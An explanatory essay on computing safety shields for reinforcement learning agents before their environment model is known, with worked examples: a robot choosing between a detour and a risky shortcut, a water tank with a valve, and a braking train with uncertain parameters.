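# Building a safety shield for a reinforcement learning agent while its environment model is still being learned

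## Why a shield needs a model and a model needs exploration

A shield keeps a reinforcement learning agent safe while it learns by blocking actions that carry too high a risk of harm. Engineers normally compute the shield in advance, from a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. For many systems, nobody has such a model. The usual way to get one is to let the agent act and record what happens, but the shield is supposed to screen those actions. The shield therefore has to protect the agent while the model is still being learned.

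### Reinforcement learning and the Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Over many runs, called episodes, it learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. To do so, the agent has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that an agent that starts without knowledge of its environment cannot tell whether an action is safe until it has taken it.

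Subtracting reward for every accident can fail badly as a way to make an agent safe. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to collect rewards near a simulated gravity well, with a strong penalty for crashing into it. Rewards were more frequent than crashes and outweighed the penalties during training, and the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield computed from the environment's true probabilities, 4.5% of episodes were unsafe.

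The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, including an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function T. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for each state and action these probabilities sum to 1 over all next states s′. They depend only on the current state and action.

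The running example is a small MDP with three states: junction, goal and fallen. A robot at the junction has to reach the goal. It can take a long detour, which its operators know to be safe, or a quicker shortcut. The detour leads to the goal with probability 1. The shortcut leads to the goal with probability 0.99 and to "fallen" with probability 0.01. The operators tolerate a 5% risk of a fall (the allowed risk), so the shortcut is acceptable. But the robot does not have the 1% figure. It has only the transition graph, which lists the possible next states after each action. For the shortcut, these are goal and fallen.

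### Saying what counts as safe

A shield needs an exact statement of what must not happen. Researchers usually write it in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things unfold over time. For example, "never enter the lava" is written G ¬lava, where G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not". This is a safety property in the technical sense because any run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is not a safety property, because however long the robot has taken, it might still arrive.

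Safety properties can also depend on the past. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Whether closing the valve is a violation depends on how long it has been open, so the state must include that duration. In general, a small automaton tracks whatever part of the past matters, and its state becomes part of the MDP's state. Every safety property then becomes a set of unsafe states to avoid, so the rest of the computation can treat a valve, a lava tile and a fallen robot the same way.

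### Computing a shield from a known model

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning. The idea of attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety at run time was slightly older. Their shield gives an absolute guarantee because it treats the environment as an opponent in a game and rules out every state from which that opponent could force a violation, however far off. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge because by the time anything abnormal shows up it is too late to brake. Computing the shield requires no probabilities, only a coarse description of the environment that covers everything the environment might do.

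To provide that guarantee, a shield must treat a one-in-a-million fall the same as a likely one, so it permanently blocks the shortcut at the junction. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) show how this can hurt performance, using a simulated delivery drone that the wind sometimes pushes off course. A shield with an allowed risk of zero made the drone take a long route around a building. Shields with allowed risks of 3% and 5% left open a path between the buildings, and the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

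Shields with a nonzero allowed risk need the probabilities. The computation runs backwards from the end of a fixed number of steps h, the horizon. Write Safe(s, h) for the highest probability of avoiding all unsafe states for h steps from state s, over every policy the agent might follow. For an unsafe state this is 0, and for any other state with no steps left it is 1. For the rest:

Safe(s, a, h) = sum over all s′ of T(s, a, s′) × Safe(s′, h − 1)

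Safe(s, h) = the largest Safe(s, a, h) over all actions a

The first line gives the probability that the agent stays safe if it takes action a now and acts as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows action a in state s if Safe(s, a, h) is at least 1 minus the allowed risk. At the junction, this probability is 1 for the detour and 0.99 for the shortcut. Both exceed 0.95, so a shield computed from the true model allows both and leaves the choice to the learner.

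Suppose an agent can step onto a slippery tile beside some lava, and any move from that tile carries a 10% chance of sliding in. Stepping onto the tile is harmless in itself, but the agent's best chance of staying safe on its next move is 0.9. Looking two steps ahead, the shield therefore also scores the step onto the tile at 0.9. If the allowed risk is 5%, the shield blocks that step, one move before the lava is in reach.

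The horizon is finite because a small risk at every step grows to near certainty over unlimited time, so an unlimited horizon would often make the shield block almost everything again. If no action in a state meets the threshold, practical shields fall back on the safest actions available. The test in each state does not count risks the agent has already taken, so a 5% threshold at every decision does not by itself keep the risk of a whole run under 5%.

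Most of this is now routine. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) offer a Python library that computes the shield from a model, a safety property and a threshold. They write that the user's remaining work is to specify the model. A shield's guarantee holds relative to that model. If the model gives the shortcut a 1% fall probability when the truth is 40%, the shield will allow the shortcut even though it was computed correctly.

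### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions, and the agent picks from those that remain. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

If the allowed risk at the junction were half a percent, the shortcut would be forbidden. A pre-shield would offer the robot only the detour. A post-shield would let the robot choose and, if it chose the shortcut, send it down the detour instead. The robot takes the same path either way, but the two shields affect learning differently. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but the designer has to credit the reward to the action the robot carried out. Otherwise the robot learns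 that choosing the shortcut earns the detour's reward.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* how to convert a pre-shield into a post-shield and vice versa. The actions that a pre-shield offers are those that the matching post-shield would leave unchanged. The choice between them is therefore largely an engineering decision, and it makes no difference to the problem of the missing model.

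### When the probabilities are only known within bounds

An agent that has gathered some data can estimate each transition probability, but only with a margin of error. An interval MDP captures this uncertainty by giving each possible transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability, while impossible transitions keep probability zero. It therefore represents a family of ordinary MDPs with the same transition graph. This family includes the true MDP if every true probability lies within its bounds.

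The shield computation then needs a rule for picking a member of the family. Brorholt and colleagues explain the two main rules with an example action. Suppose the data put its risk of reaching an unsafe state between 10% and 30%, and the allowed risk is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes the best case, 10%, and allows it.

In larger models, finding the worst case takes some computation because the probabilities after each action still have to sum to 1. The worst member of the family moves as much probability as the bounds permit from safe next states to dangerous ones. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game in which the agent picks the actions and an adversary picks the probabilities from those the data still allow. The sum over next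 states in the formula above becomes the smallest sum that the intervals permit, or the largest for the optimistic shield.

Either rule can be wrong about the 10–30% action. If the true risk is 12%, the robust shield blocks an action that the specification allows, and if it is 28%, the optimistic shield lets through one that the specification forbids. The shields disagree only while the allowed risk lies inside the interval, so more data would resolve the disagreement by narrowing the interval. Both shields would allow the action at 10–18% and block it at 22–30%.

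The optimistic shield is more permissive than the robust one, meaning that it allows everything the robust one does and more, wherever some action passes the robust test. In states where a shield has to fall back on the least bad action, this order may not hold. Heck and colleagues define permissiveness precisely by comparing the sets of policies that each shield leaves untouched. If two shields each allow something that the other blocks, neither is more permissive. The same paper uses "optimistic shield" differently, for a shield with a fully known model and the assumption that the agent behaves well on the paths it did not take. Here "optimistic" always refers to the best case within the intervals.

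Permissiveness matters for more than the reward the agent collects. What a shield permits also determines what the agent can find out.

### The circle

Before the robot first takes the shortcut, it has no data on that route, so the interval for the fall probability runs from just above 0 to 1. A robust shield compares the upper end with the 5% risk the operators tolerate and blocks the shortcut. The robot then never collects the data that would narrow the interval, so the shield never changes. The robot takes the detour forever, even though the shortcut's true risk is only 1%.

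An optimistic shield assumes the risk is at the lower end of the estimated range, so it lets the agent take the shortcut immediately. This is the right decision if the true risk is 1%, but the shield would have made the same decision if the risk were 40%.

I don't think a better method of interpreting data can help at this point, because there are no data. A shield that relies only on observations has to make the same decision whether the shortcut is nearly harmless or deadly.

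 Only a crossing can separate the two, and a crossing is what the shield has to rule on.

Brorholt and colleagues alternate between learning, estimating the model and recomputing the shield. They found in practice that a cautious first shield could close off large parts of the environment even where every action was safe. A robust shield blocks an action when the upper bound on its risk is high, either because the agent has seen many accidents or because it has no data on that action. The researchers want a final policy that is safe enough, a high reward, and few violations during training. The third aim conflicts with the other two, because finding a faster or safer route may require first trying one that looks risky.

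If the agent collects data, fits a model, and computes the shield before it starts learning, it has no shield while it collects the data. If the shortcut's fall probability is 40%, a robot that makes ten crossings to measure it will fall about four times before the shield can forbid further crossings. These falls are harmless in simulation, but a real robot would still have accidents, during data collection instead of during learning.

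Several methods start from existing data, and their guarantees cover what happens afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume data from earlier executions or from a simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a robust shield from a fixed dataset. In its experiments, an unshielded baseline policy collected that dataset by acting in the true environment, with a share of its actions chosen at random. The random share was 95% in one benchmark, where a boat travels on a river that ends in a waterfall. This is reasonable in a benchmark, and the method takes the dataset as given, but the shield offers no protection while the data are being collected.

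Good records are the right place to start where they exist, but they cover only what somebody has already tried. A year of logs from a robot that always took the detour contains thousands of safe arrivals and no crossings of the shortcut. A simulator does include crossings, but its programmers set the probability of a fall, and they had to get that number from outside the simulator.

So the agent's initial safety has to come from outside the data. Alshiekh and colleagues, citing earlier work, likewise say that an agent can explore without ever visiting an undesirable state only if it has external knowledge. The robot at the junction has one piece of such knowledge, that the detour is safe. It can therefore keep running whatever the shortcut is like, but trips down the detour will never teach it anything about the shortcut.

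## What has to be assumed before the first action

However clever its learning rule is, the robot at the junction cannot learn about the shortcut while guaranteeing safety. To see why, compare two possible environments. In the harmless one, the shortcut never causes a fall. In the deadly one, it always does. They are otherwise identical. The argument has four premises:

1. The robot cannot rule out either environment before it starts.
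2. Everything the robot can safely do leads to the same observations in both environments.
3. The robot must be safe in whichever environment it is in.
4. In the harmless environment, the shortcut earns more than the detour.

In the deadly environment, the robot must never take the shortcut. But until it takes the shortcut, it sees the same things in both environments, so it makes the same choices. It therefore never takes the shortcut in the harmless environment either. If the shortcut would earn one extra unit of reward per trip, the robot misses out on 1,000 units over 1,000 trips, and the loss keeps growing with each trip.

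Tolerating a little risk doesn't help much. Suppose the operators accept a 5% chance of a fall over the robot's whole life, and each crossing of the deadly shortcut has a 40% chance of causing a fall. If q is the probability that the robot ever takes the shortcut, its chance of falling is at least 0.4q, so q can be at most 12.5%. The same limit holds in the environment where the shortcut is harmless, because the robot cannot tell the two environments apart before its first crossing. So even there, the robot has at least an 87.5% chance of always taking the detour.

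For a robot to be safe and also find the shortcut, we have to give up a premise. An engineer who has inspected the shortcut can rule out the deadly environment. If the shortcut resembles a stretch of path that the robot can safely walk, the robot can use safe observations to tell the environments apart. Or the operators can accept a weaker guarantee. Methods for safe exploration differ largely in which of these options they use.

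### Regret that grows with every round

Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove a general version of this argument in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. In each of T rounds, their learner picks an action a, suffers a loss, and receives a noisy measurement of f\*(a), where f\* is an unknown function. The action is safe if f\*(a) ≤ 0. The learner knows only that f\* belongs to a class F of candidate functions, and it starts with a set of actions that are safe under every candidate.

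The learner's regret over T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best action that is always safe. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero if total regret grows like √T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

Their Proposition 4.6 concerns a set of actions P\* that meets three conditions:

- Every action in P\* is safe.
- The learner cannot expand P\*. Even if it knew f\* exactly on all of P\*, every action outside would be unsafe under some candidate in F that fits this knowledge.
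- The best action in P\* has a loss at least c\* higher than the best safe action overall.

If such a set exists, any algorithm that guarantees safety in every round with high probability has regret of at least T × c\*. To prove this, Sridharan and Yoo give the learner P\* as its starting set, which can only help it. The learner may play only actions it can certify as safe, and it can certify none outside P\*. At the junction, P\* contains just the detour, and c\* is the extra reward from the shortcut.

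A starting set of safe actions can be useless for learning. In one example, actions are vectors, the constraint is f·a ≤ 0 for an unknown vector f, and the starting set contains only the zero action. Since f·0 = 0 for every f, playing zero reveals nothing about f, and the learner can never confirm that any other action is safe. In another example, the constraint is f·a ≤ b for a positive number b, and the starting set contains all vectors of length up to b. The learner can then test small actions in every direction and, because the constraint is linear, use the results to predict the effect of larger ones. Regret over T rounds grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

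For a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate functions differ by some minimum amount on at least one initially safe action. This excludes pairs of environments like the harmless and the deadly one. They also show that the problem is much easier if the total violation only has to grow more slowly than T, because the learner can then play any action that is safe under at least one remaining candidate and learn from its mistakes.

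Their setting has no states, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. The impossibility result still applies to MDPs, because a problem without states is an MDP with a single state, and a method that worked for every MDP would have to work there too. The √T results are harder to extend, because in an MDP an action that is harmless in itself can still lead to a state the agent can't escape.

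### The same problem in control

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one of the simplest control problems there is. A system has a position x and a control input u, and moves according to

next x = a × x + b × u + noise

The expected next position, a × x + b × u, must stay between a negative lower limit and a positive upper limit. The controller does not know a or b. Schiffer and Janson point out that if these could be any numbers, no first action would be guaranteed to be safe. Doing nothing at position zero is an exception, but noise soon pushes the system off zero, where even doing nothing is unsafe if a is large enough.

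They therefore assume that a and b lie within known ranges, and that the designer has an initial controller that keeps the system inside the limits with a little room to spare. One of their algorithms starts by running this controller with random variations for roughly T^(2/3) steps, or about 10,000 steps out of a million. It then estimates a and b and switches to better controllers as the estimates improve. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret grows like T^(2/3), and the regret of a second algorithm grows like √T when the noise is large compared with the distance between the limits.

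Small variations on a safe controller work here because the same two numbers apply to every position and every input, whereas the detour and the shortcut have no such link. Schiffer and Janson prove their results only in one dimension, though they expect many of them to generalise. They also write that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information safe learning needs.

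Some systems require very few assumptions. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) considers a system that drifts in an unknown way while the controller pushes on it. If the controller observes only the current state, no policy can guarantee safety, because at the edge of the safe region the drift could be carrying the system outwards at any speed. If it also observes the most recent motion, however briefly, it can calculate the current drift and push against it. This requires knowing in which directions its inputs act and roughly how strongly, and being able to push in every direction as hard as necessary. The method also assumes that the system has no random noise. It works because the system moves continuously, so the controller can react at the edge, whereas the shortcut gives no such warning.

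### What a known safe policy buys

A known safe policy can let the agent explore safely if it is safer than required. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that acts in episodes of H steps. Each step has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most τ. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, but it has a "strictly safe" policy, whose expected total cost per episode, c₀, is below τ.

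The gap between c₀ and τ limits how much the robot can experiment. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the detour has a cost of 0, and τ is 0.05. The robot can then take the shortcut in a random 5% of episodes, and its expected cost stays within the limit even if it falls every time it does so.

The algorithm starts more cautiously than this, repeating only the known policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost drops below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. After that, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most τ. More policies qualify as the estimates tighten. With high probability, the agent never runs a policy that exceeds the limit, and its regret over K episodes grows like √K. Earlier algorithms for unknown transition probabilities had the same regret rate, but their total violation also grew like √K.

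A "zero violation" guarantee can still allow falls. If the shortcut always causes a fall, a robot that takes it in 5% of episodes falls in 5% of episodes, and the guarantee still holds. The limit applies to each episode separately, whereas the 5% limit in the earlier calculation covered the robot's whole lifetime. Each episode is also assumed to start from the same distribution of initial states, whatever happened in the previous one. This is reasonable for a robot in a padded test hall, but a robot that breaks when it falls would have to be replaced before the next episode.

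Liu and colleagues also cover the case where the designer knows that a strictly safe policy exists, and knows its level of risk, but does not have the policy itself. Their second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant that does not depend on K, again with high probability, but the algorithm can exceed the limit in early episodes. In this total, episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. With a limit of 5%, ten episodes at 15% risk and twenty at zero risk add up to no violation.

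With S states and A actions, the bound on how long the first algorithm may keep repeating the known policy grows with H⁴ × S³ × A / (τ − c₀)². For ten steps, ten states, two actions and a gap of 0.05, this comes to 8 billion episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Worst-case bounds tend to be loose, so the real number may be far smaller. The result is more useful as evidence that safe learning is possible in principle than as an estimate of how long it will take.

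### Being able to go back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object to the assumption of ergodicity behind most theories of exploration. In an ergodic environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo every mistake and can explore by simply favouring whatever it has tried least. They write that most physical systems would break long before this kind of exploration taught the agent much.

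One approach defines safety as the ability to return. For instance, a policy is safe at level 0.9 if, when operators recall the agent at a random moment, it can get back to its home state with a probability of at least 0.9. For a robot helicopter, this means it can probably land safely whenever the experiment ends.

The agent needs a single return policy that works across the models it still considers possible. Suppose that from some state the way home is either up or left, each with 50% probability, and a wrong turn ends in a trap. A way home certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which it is, so entering that state is unsafe.

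Moldovan and Abbeel also give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one reach the same state through the same action. They conclude that safety is a property of policies and cannot be reduced to lists of safe states and actions. This is a problem for shields that check each state separately.

Deciding whether any policy meets the paper's definition is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large instance in reasonable time. The paper replaces the definition with a stricter test that a computer can run efficiently. The test averages the models the agent considers possible and subtracts a penalty for how much they disagree.

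Suppose the robot's home is on the far side of the shortcut, and the robot thinks a 1% and a 40% chance of falling are equally likely. Its chance of getting home is 0.99 or 0.60, which averages 0.795. The penalty is the sum, over all possible next states, of how far each probability is expected to fall short of its average. For "home", the shortfall is 0.195 half the time, or 0.0975 in expectation. The expected shortfall for "fallen" is the same, so the penalty is 0.195. The test therefore scores the crossing at 0.795 − 0.195 = 0.6, which here equals the worst case. If the robot's beliefs are sound, policies that pass the test are safe, but some safe policies fail it.

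If the robot believes the outcome of each action is unrelated to the outcomes of all others, nothing it does elsewhere can make it more confident about the shortcut. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow correlated beliefs, and they call learning about actions before trying them "critical for safety". *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gets the correlation from a smoothness assumption, that similar states are about equally safe. It also requires some initial safe states and that the agent be able to return. A single initial state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself.

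### Agents that have to try everything

The two-environment argument shows that an agent with a guarantee of safety may perform badly forever. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) starts instead from a guarantee of performance and shows that the agent cannot stay out of danger.

The guarantee, called asymptotic optimality, is that in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from where it is. This is a weak requirement, since an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that for such an agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the agent never again gets a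 recognisable opportunity with at least some fixed chance of bringing the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". They reason that an advanced real-world agent that couldn't destroy itself even if it tried would have lost most of its ability to act.

The proof again compares environments that look alike. Suppose the agent keeps coming to a ledge but jumps off only twice. Another possible environment matches the true one until the third jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in without jumping again. If it never does, it stays far from optimal in the second environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every course of action that it keeps getting the opportunity to try. If each jump has at least some fixed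 chance of destroying the agent, a jump will eventually destroy it.

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning the agent never reaches a point where it can expect almost maximal rewards from then on. If it did, it could stop looking for something better. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that only become optimal on average over time.

I think the theorem is a reason to worry about asymptotic optimality more than about exploration in general. It gives no bound on when the destruction happens, which could be after a trillion steps. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A robot that knows it is in a small MDP with a given transition graph can rule out that a third jump leads to paradise.

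An agent can also decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent choosing between a certain reward of 0.5 and an action that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile, because it gives an average reward of at least 0.5875 rather than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. The agent is then right to stop trying, even though it might miss the higher reward forever.

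One proposed agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of it handing over control falls to zero. The mentor can be mediocre at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the disaster the agent is meant to avoid.

### Checking the assumptions

Shields often rely on two further assumptions. One is a known transition graph, which is enough for a shield with an allowed risk of zero. The other is a known minimum transition probability, which lets the agent learn the graph from data. Suppose every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 1%. If an outcome has not occurred in 299 tries, the agent can rule it out with 95% confidence, because an outcome with a probability of 1% would fail to occur in that many tries less than 5% of the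 time. Without a known minimum, no number of tries is enough to rule out an outcome, because its probability could always be lower.

Safe exploration cannot confirm all of these assumptions. Most of the evidence for them has to come from physics, inspection, past operation, or tests in places where failure would do little harm. New data can still refute an assumption, so designers should decide in advance what the agent will do if that happens.

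| Assumption | What it permits | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed: some states, actions or policies are safe from the start | The agent can start acting. If a seed policy is safer than necessary, the agent can spend the difference on experiments, as in the work of Liu and colleagues. | Count past runs. About 300 without a violation put the risk below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that conditions have not changed. |
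| Backup policy: a known policy keeps the system safe from wherever it takes over | The agent can break off an experiment before it causes harm. | Trigger the policy on purpose from many different states, in simulation or with a safety harness, and repeat after every hardware change. |
| Known transition graph | A shield can rule out some accidents completely, without any probabilities. | Ask engineers to list the ways each action can fail, and compare the list with logs. One unlisted transition refutes the graph. |
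| Minimum transition probability | The agent can rule out an outcome after a finite number of tries. | Derive it from the mechanism, such as measured failure rates of parts. Data from the agent can refute it but never confirm it. |
| Smoothness: similar states or actions are about equally safe | Safe observations say something about untried actions nearby. | Hold back some of the data and predict it from the rest. Look for ledges, contacts and switches, where behaviour changes abruptly. |
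| Bounded model class: the true environment is one of a limited set | The designer can exclude the deadliest environments and find a first action that is safe in all the others. | Set the bounds from physical limits, with a margin. Stop if observations fit no model in the class. |
| Resets: after a failure, the agent can start again | The agent can learn from accidents. | Cause a minor failure and test whether a restart really restores the system. Count damage to anything the restart does not repair. |

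## Building the first shield from partial knowledge

With a few of these assumptions, an engineer can compute a shield before the agent takes its first step. This shield will usually be stricter than one computed from the true probabilities. The engineer's knowledge determines how much stricter it is and what it can guarantee.

### A transition graph without probabilities

An engineer who knows every transition that can occur, but none of the probabilities, can still compute a shield for a "reach-avoid" specification, which requires the agent to reach a goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*.

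As with any shield whose allowed risk is zero, avoiding bad states here doesn't require knowing the probabilities, and neither does reaching the goal. If a robot keeps trying a door that opens with some fixed positive probability, it will eventually get through. But the agent must keep trying all the actions the shield allows, or it might stay safe without ever reaching the goal.

The result also covers agents that cannot observe their exact state. For these agents, the shield keeps a list of the states the agent might be in and updates it from the graph after each action and observation. It allows an action only if the agent can continue safely afterward without knowing which of the listed states it is in.

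A graph alone cannot support any tolerance of risk, so at the junction the shield still blocks the shortcut.

### Models that allow too much

Engineers often don't know the exact graph, but they may be able to list every real transition along with some that never happen. Such a list is an over-approximation. A shield that is safe against everything on the list is safe in reality, because the list includes all the real behaviour. But it also blocks actions that would be dangerous only if those extra transitions could happen.

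Carr and colleagues prove that an over-approximation is enough to avoid bad states, but it is not enough to reach a goal. If the list shows that a door sometimes opens when it is welded shut, the shield may let the robot into a room with no other exit. The robot will be safe there but will never reach its goal.

The valve that must stay open for three seconds comes from a larger example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent has to learn to run the tank with little energy, without letting it overflow or run dry. Nobody knows how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need that. It needs only three facts:

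- Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second.
- Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed.
- The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

In the worst case, opening the valve adds 6 litres before the agent can close it again. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so when the tank runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

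If the real inflow were always 1.5 litres per second and the outflow never fell below 0.5, three seconds would add at most 3 litres. Opening the valve at 96 litres would then be safe, but the shield would still block it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstract model and everything observed so far, the action creates a risk of violation that the agent can't remove afterwards. Engineers can therefore make the shield more permissive only by supplying a more precise model, not by improving the computation.

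Carr and colleagues consider another way to deal with an overly strict shield: training the agent with the shield in place and then phasing it out. The shield's guarantee ends once it is removed, and they suggest this approach for cases where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

### A missing transition

Suppose a pressure surge can push 3 litres per second into the tank, but the engineers left this out of the model. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. Over the next three seconds, up to 9 more litres flow in and the tank overflows. The shield's computation contained no error, and nothing in it could have revealed the omission.

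A surge can also leave the agent unprotected afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game in which any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Such behaviour leads to a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. The shield allows every action that keeps the agent in a winning state, so in paradise it allows everything. Taken literally, this means a harmless surge at 50 litres would switch off the shield for good. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that such an event proves the model wrong, so a sensible designer would use it to trigger an alarm and a backup policy.

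Engineers who are unsure whether a transition is possible should add it to the list, because including one that can't happen loses some reward, while leaving out one that can happen may lead to the loss of the tank. But if they add so many that every action might cause a fall, no action passes the test and the guarantee is meaningless.

### Physical bounds and a backup policy

For many machines, engineers know the equations of motion but not all the constants in them. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. At regular intervals, a learning agent commands an acceleration, which is negative for braking. The train responds according to

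actual acceleration = gain × commanded acceleration + offset

The gain and the offset are unknown constants. A gain below 1 makes the brakes weaker than commanded, and a positive offset pushes the train forward.

The backup policy is to brake as hard as possible. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on

guaranteed braking = lowest possible gain × B − highest possible offset

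and at speed v it needs a distance of v² / (2 × guaranteed braking) to stop.

Suppose B is 1 m/s², and engineers know that the gain is at least 0.5 and the offset at most 0.1 m/s². Guaranteed braking is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s will stop within 20² / (2 × 0.4) = 500 m.

Before allowing a command, the shield checks that the backup policy will still work afterwards. Suppose the agent requests an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² for one second, and the gain is at most 1.1. In the worst case, the train accelerates at 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.65 m/s². It covers about 20 m in that second and reaches 20.65 m/s, after which it needs 533 m to stop. The shield therefore allows the command if at least 553 m of track remain, and otherwise brakes.

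The shield needs information only about how much harm the agent's command can do in one second, because the backup policy takes over after that. This would help on a long ridge where the robot could detect its footing getting worse and turn back, but not at the junction, where the robot falls before any backup can take over.

A backup policy can also certify a situation as safe only if that same policy can recover from it. A car whose backup is to brake in a straight line has to stay at least its full stopping distance from an obstacle, even if it could easily steer around it.

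### One proof for every value of the bounds

A shield with fixed bounds would make the train keep 500 m clear forever, even if its brakes turned out to be nearly perfect. Feng and colleagues let the shield use better bounds as they become available, without a new safety proof each time. They write the bounds as symbols in the proof, so it holds for any correct values.

The designer writes down the controller's rules, the equations of motion and the safety condition, together with an invariant, a condition that stays true from one control cycle to the next. For the train, the invariant is that guaranteed braking is positive and the train can stop before the end of its track. The designer then has to prove four things about the controller and the invariant:

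1. If the invariant holds, the train is safe.
2. If the invariant holds before a control cycle, it holds after it, whichever allowed command the agent chooses.
3. At least one command is always allowed.
4. Tighter bounds can only make the invariant more permissive.

Condition 4 means that a safe state remains safe as knowledge improves. Suppose measurements show that the gain is at least 0.9 and the offset at most 0.02. Guaranteed braking rises to 0.88 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s falls from 500 m to about 227 m, so every position that was safe under the old bounds is still safe. If the measurements also show that the gain is at most 1, the agent can accelerate with as little as 260 m of track left, where it previously needed 553 m.

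Loosening a bound could leave the shield unable to certify any command. For example, a train that relied on the new bounds might be 240 m from the end at 20 m/s, but under the old bounds it would need 500 m to stop. The system therefore replaces a bound only with a tighter one. This is reasonable as long as the gain and the offset really are constant. If the brakes wear until the gain is 0.7, the stored bound of 0.9 is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

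### Getting bounds from noisy measurements

The system tightens the bounds by measuring the train's actual acceleration. Subtracting the measurements for two different commands cancels the offset. Suppose the average measured acceleration is 0.485 m/s² when the agent commands 0.5, and −0.94 m/s² when it commands −1. The measurements differ by 1.425 and the commands by 1.5, so the estimated gain is 1.425 / 1.5 = 0.95. With a margin of 0.05 for noise, the gain is at least 0.9. When the train coasts, the command is zero, so the measured acceleration is the offset itself. If it averages 0.01 m/s², a margin of 0.01 puts the upper bound on the offset at 0.02.

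The margin depends on the noise and on the chance of error the designer accepts. For a one-in-a-million chance of error and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s², a single coasting measurement needs a margin of about 0.095 m/s². An average of 100 measurements needs a tenth of that.

Each new bound uses up part of a "safety budget", the total allowed probability that some bound is wrong. Methods that limit violations over a whole training run use a different kind of budget. Feng and colleagues prove that if the initial bounds are correct and the invariant holds at the start, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the shield keeps working.

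An agent may learn when to spend the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing the measured values. Otherwise, it could take twenty measurements and keep the most favourable one. The system also can't use the same measurement in more than one control cycle. An early measurement can influence where the train goes next, so the train's new state can reveal something about the measured value, which the agent could use to pick favourable data.

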